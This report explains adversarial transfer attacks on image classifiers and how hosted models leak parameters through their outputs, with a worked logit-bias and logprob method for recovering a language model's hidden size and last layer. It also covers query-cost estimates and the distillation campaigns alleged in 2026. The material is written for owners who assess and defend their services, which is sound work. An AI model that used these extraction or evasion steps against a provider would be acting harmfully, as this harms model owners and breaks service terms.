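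Attacks fail to transfer when they exploit something peculiar to the surrogate. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared more than a hundred transfer attacks, mostly using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and making no queries to the target. An attack that took one large step along the gradient fooled ResNet-50 49.2% of the time and VGG-16, a network of a similar type, 54.6% of the time. Taking ten small steps instead raised success on ResNet-50 to 99.6% but lowered it on VGG-16 to 36.5%. The ten-step attack fooled a vision transformer, which has a very different architecture, 7.5% of the time. The extra steps had fitted the changes in the images too closely to ResNet-50.

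Newer methods avoid this by randomly varying the image or the surrogate while calculating the gradient. The best of them reached 98.8% on VGG-16 and 90.6% on the vision transformer, using the same surrogate. A low transfer rate in an older test may therefore be due more to a weak attack than to a safe target. Wang and colleagues also found that several newer attacks did worse than older ones that the newer attacks' inventors had left out of their comparisons.

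Targeted attacks transfer less well, because both models have to give the same specific wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues mention an earlier attack on Clarifai in which only 18% of the targeted examples transferred. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the method that did best on undefended models had a success rate of 80.5% on VGG-16, but only 0.2% on a model defended by adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. Another method reached 45.2% against the same defended model but only 19.7% on VGG-16, so an attacker who doesn't know about the defence may well pick the wrong method.

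Papernot and colleagues found that adversarial training protected a digit classifier much better when the changes used in training were as large as the attacker's. Attacks from a surrogate still worked 38.54% of the time when the training changes were half that size, compared with 1.31% when they were the same size.

An attacker who can't query the target also has trouble knowing when to stop, whereas one with the parameters could check whether more steps were helping. In *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (2023), Suya, Suri and colleagues found that targeted attacks fooled the surrogate almost at once, while success against the target kept rising long afterwards. One attack's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when they ran it for longer. But in an attack on an adversarially trained model, success peaked after about ten steps, even though the attack still seemed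 to be improving on the surrogate.

### What a published relative gives away

The best surrogate for a closed model is usually a related published model, such as an earlier version. Suya and colleagues explain that an attacker who uses a public model trained on data much like the target's benefits from that data even without seeing any of it.

Knowing the target's architecture also helps. Papernot and colleagues trained their own target and attacked it with nine surrogates. The surrogate with the target's architecture had a transfer rate of 75.74%, while the other eight had rates between 43% and 66%. The researchers considered this difference limited, since even mismatched architectures worked fairly often.

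Defended models related to the target can be especially useful to an attacker. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that defended systems of the same family stay sensitive to the same regions of an image, so breaking one helps to break the others. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) concludes that models hardened against adversarial examples make better surrogates than ordinary models do. An owner who publishes a hardened model and keeps its successor closed may therefore give attackers a better tool than an ordinary model would.

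The owner can measure better than anyone how much a particular published relative of the closed model helps an attacker. They can prepare adversarial examples on the published model, run them on the closed one and count how many work. They should use several of the stronger transfer methods, and include targeted attacks if those matter, because a single weak attack would make the closed model look safer than it is. A lenient test can make it look less safe than it is, and *Shared Vulnerabilities* warns that one common test overestimates how well attacks transfer.

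### How assumptions change the price

Suya and colleagues reviewed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by the attacker's queries, feedback, data and ready-made models. The seven-entry list also covers most of these. If two attacks differ on these points, their query counts may be a poor guide to which is better.

Feedback makes a large difference. With 10,000 queries, the best labels-only attack in the review succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks that saw all the scores almost always succeeded. Many commercial services return only the scores of the few most likely classes. Suya and colleagues found only one attack designed for this case, by Ilyas and colleagues, and built a better one from Square Attack. When they tested both with only the top score visible, a labels-only attack that ignored the score mostly beat them.

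In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues needed about 54 times as many queries when the top score was hidden. By 2023 a labels-only attack had outperformed their attack that used the score, so hiding it no longer gained the owner much against the attacks that Suya and colleagues tested. The score surely contains useful information, and someone may yet find a good way to use it. A measured query count reflects only the best attack tried so far, so the true minimum may be lower.

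Surrogates can make as much difference as feedback. An earlier paper reported that its new attack, which used four surrogate models, needed 1,242 queries on average, compared with 2,317 for Square Attack, which used none. Suya and colleagues prepared adversarial examples on the same four surrogates, tried them on the target, and then used Square Attack only on the images that had failed. The average fell to 117 queries, with a success rate of 100%, so the new attack's apparent advantage had come from its extra knowledge. Combining surrogates with queries has since become common, and *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes a growing number of attacks that learn from surrogates or image generators before querying the target.

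The review found no attacks designed for someone with plenty of data that only partly resembles the training data. Many real attackers are probably in this position, since anyone can collect such data from the internet. Suya and colleagues also caution that image classification is not itself critical to security, and that there is little evidence on how well the results carry over to fields such as malware detection. Applying this section's estimates to a chatbot or a malware filter would require new measurements.

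### Stating the attacker's cost

An owner can turn all this into an estimate for their own model in six steps.

1. Define success. State how many inputs the attacker needs to get through, how much they may change each one, and whether any wrong answer will do.
2. State what the attacker has, using the seven-entry list. Include every public model that could serve as a surrogate.
3. Find the cheapest attack that fits, and run it on the real model until the success rate levels off. Try combinations, such as surrogates first and queries afterwards.
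4. Count the queries. If the attacker spends S queries on preparation and q on each attempt, and a share p of the attempts succeed, then N successes take about S + N × q / p queries.
5. Convert the queries into money and time. Multiply by the price per query, then add computing, extra accounts and people's working hours. For the time, divide the queries by the daily limit for all the accounts together, and add the time that the attack runs on the attacker's own machines.
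6. Compare the total with what the attacker stands to gain, and with the cost of getting the same result in some other way.

A hypothetical seller wants to get 500 photographs of counterfeit handbags past an online marketplace's image classifier. Each photograph that gets through earns $2, so the job is worth $1,000. The classifier returns all its scores. The seller has ten accounts, each of which can send 1,000 queries a day at $1 per 1,000. This example assumes that attacks on the classifier always succeed and need as many queries as in the test by Suya and colleagues.

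| | Queries only | Four surrogates first |
|---|---|---|
| **Queries per photograph** | 2,317 | 117 |
| **Total queries** | 1,158,500 | 58,500 |
| **Cost of queries** | $1,159 | $59 |
| **Extra work to set up the surrogates** | – | $300 |
| **Total cost** | $1,159 | $359 |
| **Time with ten accounts** | 116 days | 6 days |

With surrogates, the seller makes a profit within a week instead of waiting nearly four months and losing money. A marketplace that left public models out of its threat model would wrongly conclude that its price per query was enough to deter attackers. Working hours also belong in the estimate, since in the table's second column they cost five times as much as the queries.

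The price deters this seller because they need hundreds of successes and want a profit. An attacker who needs only one photograph pays about $2 even without surrogates. An attacker with a political motive or government backing may not care about the cost. A strict limit on queries is a better defence against such attackers than the price, if the owner can link their accounts or recognise a long series of nearly identical images.

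The owner should also expect attacks to need fewer queries over time. Estimating the full gradient takes 30 million queries, while recent attacks use fewer than 1,000. That reduction, by a factor of more than 30,000, came entirely from better methods, without any leak of parameters. If an attack needs only slightly too many queries to be practical today, it would be unwise to assume that it will stay impractical for the whole life of the product.

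The sixth step can make the rest of the calculation unnecessary. Vassilev and colleagues note that the phishers in the study by Apruzzese and colleagues needed only to crop, mask or blur images. If the handbag seller can get past the classifier by blurring a logo, the marketplace should fix that before estimating how hard it would be for the seller to obtain a gradient.

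## Finding out what a closed model reveals through its answers

An attacker who collects enough answers from a hosted model can sometimes work out some of its parameters. An attacker who wants only the model's abilities can train another model on the answers, which is easier. Offering a large model only through a hosted service has so far protected nearly all of its parameters from extraction through its answers, but it protects the model's abilities much less.

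### Solving a simple model as equations

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied models from services that returned precise confidence scores. Their simplest target was logistic regression, which turns a weighted total of its inputs, s, into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The formula can be inverted to give s = ln(p / (1 − p)). If the service returns p, each query gives the attacker one equation in which only the weights and the constant are unknown. A model with d inputs has d weights and one constant, so d + 1 queries are normally enough to solve for all of them.

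Suppose the spam filter returned the probability that an email is spam. An attacker could then recover the whole model with four queries. An empty email gets 50%, which converts to a total of 0, so the constant is 0. An email that contains only "prize" gets 95.3%, which converts to 3. "Click" gets 88.1%, or 2, and "meeting" gets 11.9%, or −2.

The researchers trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, then extracted them through the query interface as if the models belonged to someone else. Each copy gave the same answer as the original on every input the researchers tested.

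| Service and type of model | Training data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon, logistic regression | Census records | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML, decision tree | Credit applications | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML, decision tree | A survey about steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input and follows a different branch for each result, so it has no weights to solve for. But the confidence score at the end of a branch is often unique, so an attacker can use it to identify which branch an input took. The researchers mapped the whole tree by changing inputs and watching the score.

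The obvious remedy is to return only the label. Tramèr and colleagues still made copies that agreed with the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs, though they needed up to 100 times as many queries. The extra queries would have deterred few attackers, because Google's minimum price at the time was $0.50 per 1,000 queries, so even 150,000 would have cost only $75.

The number of queries needed to extract a model grows with its number of parameters. Solving for every weight in one of the real spam filters that Lowd and Meek attacked would take about 290,000 queries, even if the filter returned exact probabilities. Their spammer needed fewer than 70,000 test emails to get past it, and so didn't need to extract the whole filter.

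### Finding the width of a language model

A language model reads some text and gives every possible next word a raw score, or logit. It converts the logits into probabilities and uses these to choose a word. (Strictly, it chooses among tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Just before this, the model has condensed the text into a list of h numbers, the hidden vector. Its last layer is a table of weights, W, with one row of h weights for each word. The model multiplies the hidden vector by a word's row and adds up the results, much as the spam filter does with its word counts:

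logits = W × hidden vector

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that extracted the last layer of closed OpenAI models. The attack works because a language model has far more tokens to choose from than numbers in its hidden vector. GPT-4 has about 100,000 tokens, for example, while the hidden vectors of the published LLaMA models have 4,096 to 8,192 numbers.

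A toy model with four words and a hidden size of two shows how the attack works. The attacker can see the logits in the last three columns, but not the rows of W or the hidden vectors.

| Word | Row of W | Prompt A, hidden vector (1, 2) | Prompt B, hidden vector (3, 1) | Prompt C, hidden vector (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| fish | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
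| bird | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 10 |

For all four words, the logit for prompt C is twice the logit for B minus the logit for A. This would be a strange coincidence if the four logits could vary freely. With a hidden size of two, a relation like this has to hold, because any third hidden vector is a mixture of the first two, and the logits mix in the same way. If the attacker keeps sending prompts and every new column of logits is a mixture of the first two, they can conclude that the hidden size is two.

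For a real model, the attacker puts n responses side by side as the columns of a table Q. Then Q = W × H, where the columns of H are the n hidden vectors. The rank of a table is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a mixture of the others. The rank of Q can't be greater than h, and with more than h responses it almost always equals h.

Real logits contain rounding errors, so the mixtures are never exact. The researchers therefore used singular value decomposition, a calculation that finds the independent patterns in a table and measures the strength of each. The strength drops sharply after the last real pattern. They first tried this on six published models, where they could check the answer. For LLaMA 65B they found 8,192 dimensions, give or take two, which matches the true size. The only clear miss was GPT-2 Small, for which they found 757 instead of 768, but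 that model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

The same responses also reveal W in a disguised form. In the toy case, prompts A and B give the rows (1, 3) for "cat", (2, 1) for "dog", (3, 4) for "fish" and (0, 5) for "bird". These look different from the true rows because each is the true row multiplied by the same 2-by-2 table, G, whose rows are (1, 3) and (2, 1). This multiplication preserves relations between words, so the row for "fish" is the sum of the rows for "cat" and "dog" in both versions.

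The attacker can't remove G by looking at more logits, because a model with the last layer W × G and hidden vectors multiplied by the inverse of G would give exactly the same logits as the real one. In mathematical terms, the attacker has recovered W up to an invertible transformation.

### What the attack cost on OpenAI's models

The researchers knew of no commercial service that returned every logit. OpenAI's service returned the logarithms of the probabilities, or logprobs, for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a number to the logits of tokens they chose, a setting called logit bias. By using the two features together, a customer could work out the rest of the logits.

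A logprob is a logit minus an amount that is the same for every word in that response, so the gap between two words' logprobs equals the gap between their logits. Suppose the toy service shows only the top two words, which for prompt A are "fish" and "dog". If the attacker adds 10 to the logit for "bird", the service shows "bird" and "fish" instead, with "bird" ahead by 7. Without the added 10, the logit for "bird" is 3 below the logit for "fish". Repeating this for the other words fills in the column. With five logprobs per response, each query revealed four logits.

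| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering W, up to G |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had given permission for the tests and confirmed that all five sizes were correct, but asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers recovered W only for the first two models, to protect the weights of the others. They deleted the data afterwards.

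Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness at about the same time and did publish an estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 responses in February 2024, and the strength of the patterns dropped between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and any faulty responses would have raised the count. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, so they thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably used about as many for each query. Its total could be much higher if only part of the model works on each query. The guess is reasonable, but the measurement was about 500 higher, and only OpenAI can confirm the true width.

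### How the providers changed their services

The researchers' blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), gives the timeline. They first thought of the attack in 2020, but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial services. They warned the companies in December. Google changed its service after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies restricted combining logit bias and logprobs in the same query. Anthropic's service had never offered logit bias, so the attack did not work on it.

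One customer reported on OpenAI's forum, in *Logit_bias does not work now*, that logit bias still affected which word the model chose but no longer changed the reported logprobs. The customer had been using the setting to see the probabilities of a few chosen words and was looking for another way to do it. In 2025 another customer reported, in *API parameter logit_bias is non-functional, not affecting output at all*, that the setting did nothing on several OpenAI models. It isn't clear from these messages whether OpenAI intended that.

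The March 2024 change made the attack take more queries but did not prevent it. An attacker who sees no logprobs can raise the bias on "bird" little by little until the model outputs it. For prompt A this happens at a bias just above 3, which gives the attacker the same number as before. The best method of this kind that Carlini and colleagues tested needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when logprobs were available.

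Finlayson and colleagues thought providers didn't need to change anything. Knowing the hidden size doesn't help a competitor improve their own model, and the leak lets customers check what they are paying for. The set of all the logits a model can produce works as a signature. If the logits for a prompt change but the signature stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden instruction or retrained only part of the model. If the signature changes completely, the provider has probably retrained the whole model. An auditor could also catch a company secretly reselling someone else's published model, unless the company has fine-tuned it slightly to change the signature.

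### How much stays hidden

An attacker with the last layer is still far from having a working copy. In LLaMA 65B, W contains 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the model. The other layers, which produce the hidden vector, contain nonlinear functions, and a single nonlinear function is enough to make the attack fail. The researchers think the attack probably can't be extended to the whole model, and they saw no immediate practical use for the layer they extracted.

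One suggested way to remove the disguise relies on the fact that companies often store weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits. In principle, only one choice of G would produce a table of properly rounded weights, but no known fast method would find it in every case.

A model's size also protects it. As a rough rule, each number a service returns gives the attacker at most one equation, so the attacker needs at least as many numbers as the model has unknown parameters. Services typically return no more than 20 probabilities at a time, according to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026). If a service returned 20 for each word of output, an attacker would have to collect 20 billion words to get enough equations for a model with 400 billion parameters, and then find a way to solve them.

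Researchers have had more success with much smaller networks, using ideas from cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers. Most of these attacks target ReLU networks, whose neurons output zero unless the weighted sum of their inputs is positive. As an attacker gradually changes the input, the network's output follows a straight line until some neuron switches on or off, and then the line bends. The attacker works out the weights from the positions of the bends.

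Early attacks needed exact logits. By 2025 researchers had published one that used only labels and, they argued, ran in polynomial time, meaning the work does not grow exponentially with network size. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes the polynomial-time claim. A neuron that is almost always on hardly ever causes a bend, and one such neuron can stop the attack. Observing it switch becomes exponentially harder as the number of layers grows. The paper also proposes a partial workaround, which recovers the missing information from deeper layers.

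Three papers from 2026 continue this line of research. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* tests a labels-only attack on small networks, including LeNet-5, an image classifier from the 1990s. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* addresses the problem that a bend reveals a neuron's weights but not on which side of the bend the neuron is active. *Extraction meets Distillation* combines these techniques with training on the target's outputs.

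In 2024, Carlini and colleagues explained why attacks of this type did not work on commercial language models. An attacker can't change a word gradually, as they can a number. Language models also contain components that the attacks can't handle, return less precise outputs, and are several orders of magnitude larger.

### Copying abilities by distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's outputs. Suppose a company wants its model to write better software. It sends programming tasks to a stronger model, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar answers to the same tasks. Because this training adjusts only the parameters of the company's model, the company doesn't need to know the stronger model's parameters, and the two models can have different architectures.

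Papernot and colleagues built their surrogates in much the same way, but a surrogate only has to resemble the target closely enough for attacks to transfer, while a distiller wants the target's skill. The parameter extraction attacks above aim for fidelity, which means giving the same output as the original for every input. A distiller only needs accuracy, which means doing as well as the original on the tasks that matter to them.

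Besides final answers, the stronger model can write out its reasoning, which gives the weaker model an example of each step. It can also invent new tasks or grade the weaker model's attempts. The developer can use those grades in reinforcement learning, training the weaker model to score higher.

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

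### The campaigns alleged in 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it made a larger accusation against Alibaba. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported for Reuters on a letter in which Anthropic counted almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The exchanges in that period would average about 640,000 a day.

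| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Main abilities targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other answers, rewriting politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of tools, coding, operating a computer |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Not listed in the Reuters report |

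Anthropic says it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, and that MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic also says it has "high confidence" in its attribution of all three February campaigns, and that other companies confirmed some of its findings. But the counts come from Anthropic's own records, so outsiders have to take them largely on trust. OpenAI made similar accusations early in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

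On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accuses the same four companies, together with StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. It calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy for developing AI, "not merely a supplement".

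The advisory lists the American models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes two models that came out after that period. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out the following month. R1 came out in early 2025, months before either model. DeepSeek released several versions of V3, and later ones could have used data from newer American models. Even so, the mismatched dates weaken the advisory as evidence about how DeepSeek made R1.

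China denied the accusations throughout the year. Its embassy in Washington called a similar White House claim in April "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that the day after the advisory appeared, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", and the ministry urged the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears". It also reports that four of the accused companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, did not immediately reply when asked about the advisory.

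### How much of China's progress it explains

Even the accusers disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI development. The agencies describe it as central. In February Anthropic wrote that the companies' advances depend "in significant part" on it. Just Security quoted Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calling it "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress.

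Opinions differ somewhat on how far distillation can take a developer. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April that distillers cannot reproduce the full abilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He also expected their models to become less reliable as American companies got better at stopping distillation. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July that distillation would not let China match or overtake the US, but could bring its best models "within a few months" of the American ones. He argued that distillation needs much less computing power than training from scratch, and so makes up for some of the chips China cannot buy.

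The counts of exchanges can't settle this, because they measure how much data a company collected, not how much its model improved. DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies accused in February, made less than 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic reported, but 150,000 well-chosen examples of reasoning could matter a lot in the last stages of training. The advisory also accuses DeepSeek of using several other American models.

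A direct test of how much distillation helped would be to train the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. Only the accused companies have what they need to run this test properly, and they have little reason to publish the result. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer. It supports restrictions on selling chips to China, and argues that people who see Chinese progress as proof that the restrictions have failed are overlooking distillation. Its argument may be right, but the public evidence that distillation took place on a large scale is much stronger than the evidence of how much it achieved.

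### A check that an owner can run

An owner can test how much their own service reveals and, unlike an attacker, already knows the right answers. The first step is to list everything the service returns and every setting customers can change. For a language model, this includes the text, the number of logprobs and their precision, logit bias, any explanations and any written reasoning.

The owner can then try to find the model's hidden size using only a customer's access, and count the queries needed. Suppose the hidden size is 4,096. An attacker needs logits for only slightly more words than that, not for the whole vocabulary. For 4,200 words on each of 4,200 prompts, that is about 17.6 million logits. If logprobs and logit bias can be used together, each query gives four logits, so this takes 4.4 million queries. With logit bias alone, each logit takes 3.7 queries, for a total of 65 million.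 At 10,000 queries a day, the attack would take about 15 months in the first case and 18 years in the second. These figures are probably too high, since Carlini and colleagues also found ways to get more out of each query, and an attacker might have several accounts.

Next, the owner can weigh what each restriction would cost customers against what would still leak.

| Restriction | What customers lose | What still leaks |
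|---|---|---|
| Stop logit bias from changing the reported logprobs | A way to see the probabilities of words they choose | The same logits, at 10 or more times the cost |
| Replace logit bias with a list of banned words | The ability to make words slightly more or less likely | The logprobs of the top few words |
| Stop returning logprobs | A measure of how sure the model is, and a way to detect changes to it | The text, and the logits too if logit bias remains |
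| Stop returning explanations | Help with finding errors and challenging decisions | Explanations that the attacker works out from the predictions |
| Hide the model's reasoning | A way to check how it reached an answer | The answers, and any reasoning that the model writes on request |

Just 20 logprobs from a single request can reveal the number format a model uses for its logits. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues looked for a constant that, added to all 20, would turn them back into numbers that a particular format can store exactly. They found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a 32-bit format, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit one. This reveals much less than a layer of weights would, and many owners could reasonably accept it to keep logprobs available.

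Removing explanations may also protect a model less than its owner expects. Oksuz and colleagues describe attackers who build their own explanations from a model's predictions, so some attacks still work after the service stops providing explanations.

An owner who mainly wants to hide a model's size can change the model itself. Carlini and colleagues added extra columns to the last layer of GPT-2 Small and fed random noise into them, so that the model appeared to have a hidden size of 1,024 instead of 768. The additions were too weak to affect its predictions noticeably.

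None of these measures prevents distillation, because a distiller needs only the answers that customers pay for. But the owner can estimate the risk by training a public model on 10,000 of their own model's answers in one field and testing it before and after. The improvement shows roughly what a competitor could gain for the price of 10,000 queries. If the improvement is large, the owner will have to rely on noticing distillers and closing their accounts. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out that single queries usually look harmless, so the owner has to look for patterns across many of them.

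The US agencies also advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful as training data. But a company could mistake a legitimate customer who sends thousands of similar requests for a distiller, and that customer would get worse answers without knowing why.

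## Weighing the commercial reasons to keep parameters closed

Competitors can copy some of a closed model's abilities by distillation, but only the owner can sell the model itself. Income from those sales has to pay for training, and it depends on how soon someone else offers a comparable model. Publishing the parameters can be the better business decision for a company that makes its money from something else.

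### What a hosted service lets an owner sell

Training a large model costs a great deal before the model earns anything, but the finished file can be copied for almost nothing, and the copy works as well as the original. Film studios and software companies have the same problem, but the owner of a hosted model can avoid it because customers never receive the file. The owner can charge for each use, set terms (such as a ban on using the answers to build a competing model) and close the accounts of customers who break them.

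陈 (Chen, 2026), in *硅谷最牛兄妹档还在讲着最昂贵的故事，但中国大模型已把价格打到冰点*, describes three ways Anthropic sells access to Claude. Individuals and teams pay subscriptions of $20 to $200 a month. Software companies pay per token and build Claude into their own products. Large organisations often buy it through their existing cloud accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. When customers pay by use, Anthropic earns more as they use Claude more. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, meaning roughly that existing customers were spending nine times as much as a year before.

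Keeping Claude's parameters secret stops other companies from selling it, but customers who pay by use can still leave easily. As Chen reports, Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that many of its large customers aren't bound by long-term contracts, and a developer can switch to another company's model by changing a few lines of settings. In one week of September 2026, developers on the model marketplace OpenRouter spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in two and a half years.

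AI companies' costs are large and mostly fixed in advance. According to Rijo, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and has commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Only part of that sum is for training, since it also covers answering customers' queries. Companies have little time to earn the money back. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues that the best models lose their value within months, when newer ones appear.

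### Recovering the cost of training

Suppose a developer spends $600 million on training a model. Running it costs $0.40 per million tokens and the developer charges $1, which leaves a margin of $0.60. Customers buy 200 trillion tokens a month, or 200 million lots of a million. The time needed to recover the training cost is

months = training cost / (margin per million tokens × millions of tokens sold per month)

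which gives 600 million / (0.60 × 200 million) = 5 months. If a newer model replaces this one after ten months, the developer makes a profit of $600 million.

Now suppose other companies can download the parameters and host the same model. They have the same running costs as the developer but no training costs, so they make money at any price above $0.40. Say competition lowers the price to $0.50 and the developer keeps half of its customers.

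| | Only the owner can host | Rivals host the same model |
|---|---|---|
| **Price per million tokens** | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| **Running cost per million tokens** | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| **Owner's sales per month** | 200 trillion tokens | 100 trillion tokens |
| **Owner's margin per month** | $120 million | $10 million |
| **Time to recover $600 million** | 5 months | 60 months |
| **Result after ten months** | $600 million profit | $500 million loss |

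These figures are invented, although the $1 price is realistic. According to Chen, businesses paid $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and $0.68 by the autumn.

The developer ends up $1.1 billion worse off, with a model that is as good as before and just as widely used. Customers save $1 billion of that through lower prices, and the rival hosts earn the other $100 million, so in the short run publishing only transfers money, mostly to customers. But a developer who expects this won't spend $600 million on the next model. Lower prices would probably increase demand, but at a margin of $0.10 the developer would have to sell 600 trillion tokens a month to break even, three times what it sold before.

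A developer would probably lose less money if its model were stolen than if it published the parameters. A company that openly sold access to a stolen model would risk a lawsuit in any country that enforces trade secrets, so the price of access would fall mainly in places where the thief could sell without that risk.

### What owners have said

When OpenAI launched GPT-3 as a hosted service in 2020, it said openly that it was not publishing the model partly because income from the service would help pay for research. It also said that few organisations could afford to run such a large model anyway, and that it could respond to misuse more easily if it controlled access.

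In March 2023 OpenAI published its technical report on GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size, architecture, hardware, training data or training method. It cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was at that time a more important reason than safety, though he expected that to change.

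Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026, before offering shares to the public. A prospectus is useful evidence because investors can sue a company that misleads them. But the threat of lawsuits also encourages companies to list every risk they can think of, so listing a risk is only weak evidence that the company takes it seriously.

According to Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, Anthropic's prospectus warns that stricter rules in the US and other Western countries could let competitors elsewhere innovate and grow faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to "close the loop" by using its AI to develop better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Rijo reports that the amended version of 2 November adds that Anthropic may "imminently"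 meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI.

If that is right, the worked example leaves out much of the parameters' value. A rival who obtained them could sell tokens cheaply, but could also use the model for their own research without paying Anthropic's prices, obeying its terms or letting it see what they were doing. This is an inference from the plan rather than a statement in the prospectus, but that risk would give Anthropic a commercial reason to guard even a model it never sold.

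### Why the law rewards secrecy

In the US, the Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. The law firm Venable's guide *When Proprietary Code Escapes* (2026) notes that the Act covers technical and engineering information, including programs and code. Parameters seem to fit the definition well. The owner doesn't have to register or describe them, whereas a patent requires publishing the invention and expires after about 20 years.

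Trade-secret protection lasts only as long as the secret. In 2026 Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. The Innovation Attorney's *The Claude Source Code Leak* considers the company's trade-secret claim to that code badly damaged, because the mistake suggests that it did not take reasonable measures to keep the code secret. The leak didn't include Claude's parameters, but the same rule would apply to them, so an owner who guards parameters carelessly may lose both the secret and the right to sue over it.

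US law also allows people to develop the same thing independently or to work out a secret from a product they obtained lawfully. A customer who calculates part of a model from its answers might rely on the second rule. The owner would reply that the customer broke the terms of service, perhaps by using fake accounts, and a court could well agree. The owner has a much clearer case against a thief who copies the file.

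Copyright doesn't depend on secrecy, so it would be useful to an owner whose parameters were already public. But it protects human expression, and nobody writes parameters by hand. Venable cites *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in which a US appeals court held in 2025 that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted. People who select, arrange or edit AI-generated material may still own copyright in what they contributed.

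An owner could argue that its engineers made creative choices when they selected the data and designed the training, and that a file of parameters works much like a computer program, which copyright covers. An opponent could reply that these choices belong to a method, and copyright doesn't protect methods. The high cost of training doesn't help the owner's case, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 1991, in a case about a telephone directory, that hard work alone does not create a copyright.

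A separate dispute concerns other people's copyright in the works developers use for training. *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement in its prospectus that courts have not authoritatively resolved how some copyright doctrines apply to this use. This gives owners another reason for caution, since anyone with a published model's parameters can search the model for memorised text for as long as they like.

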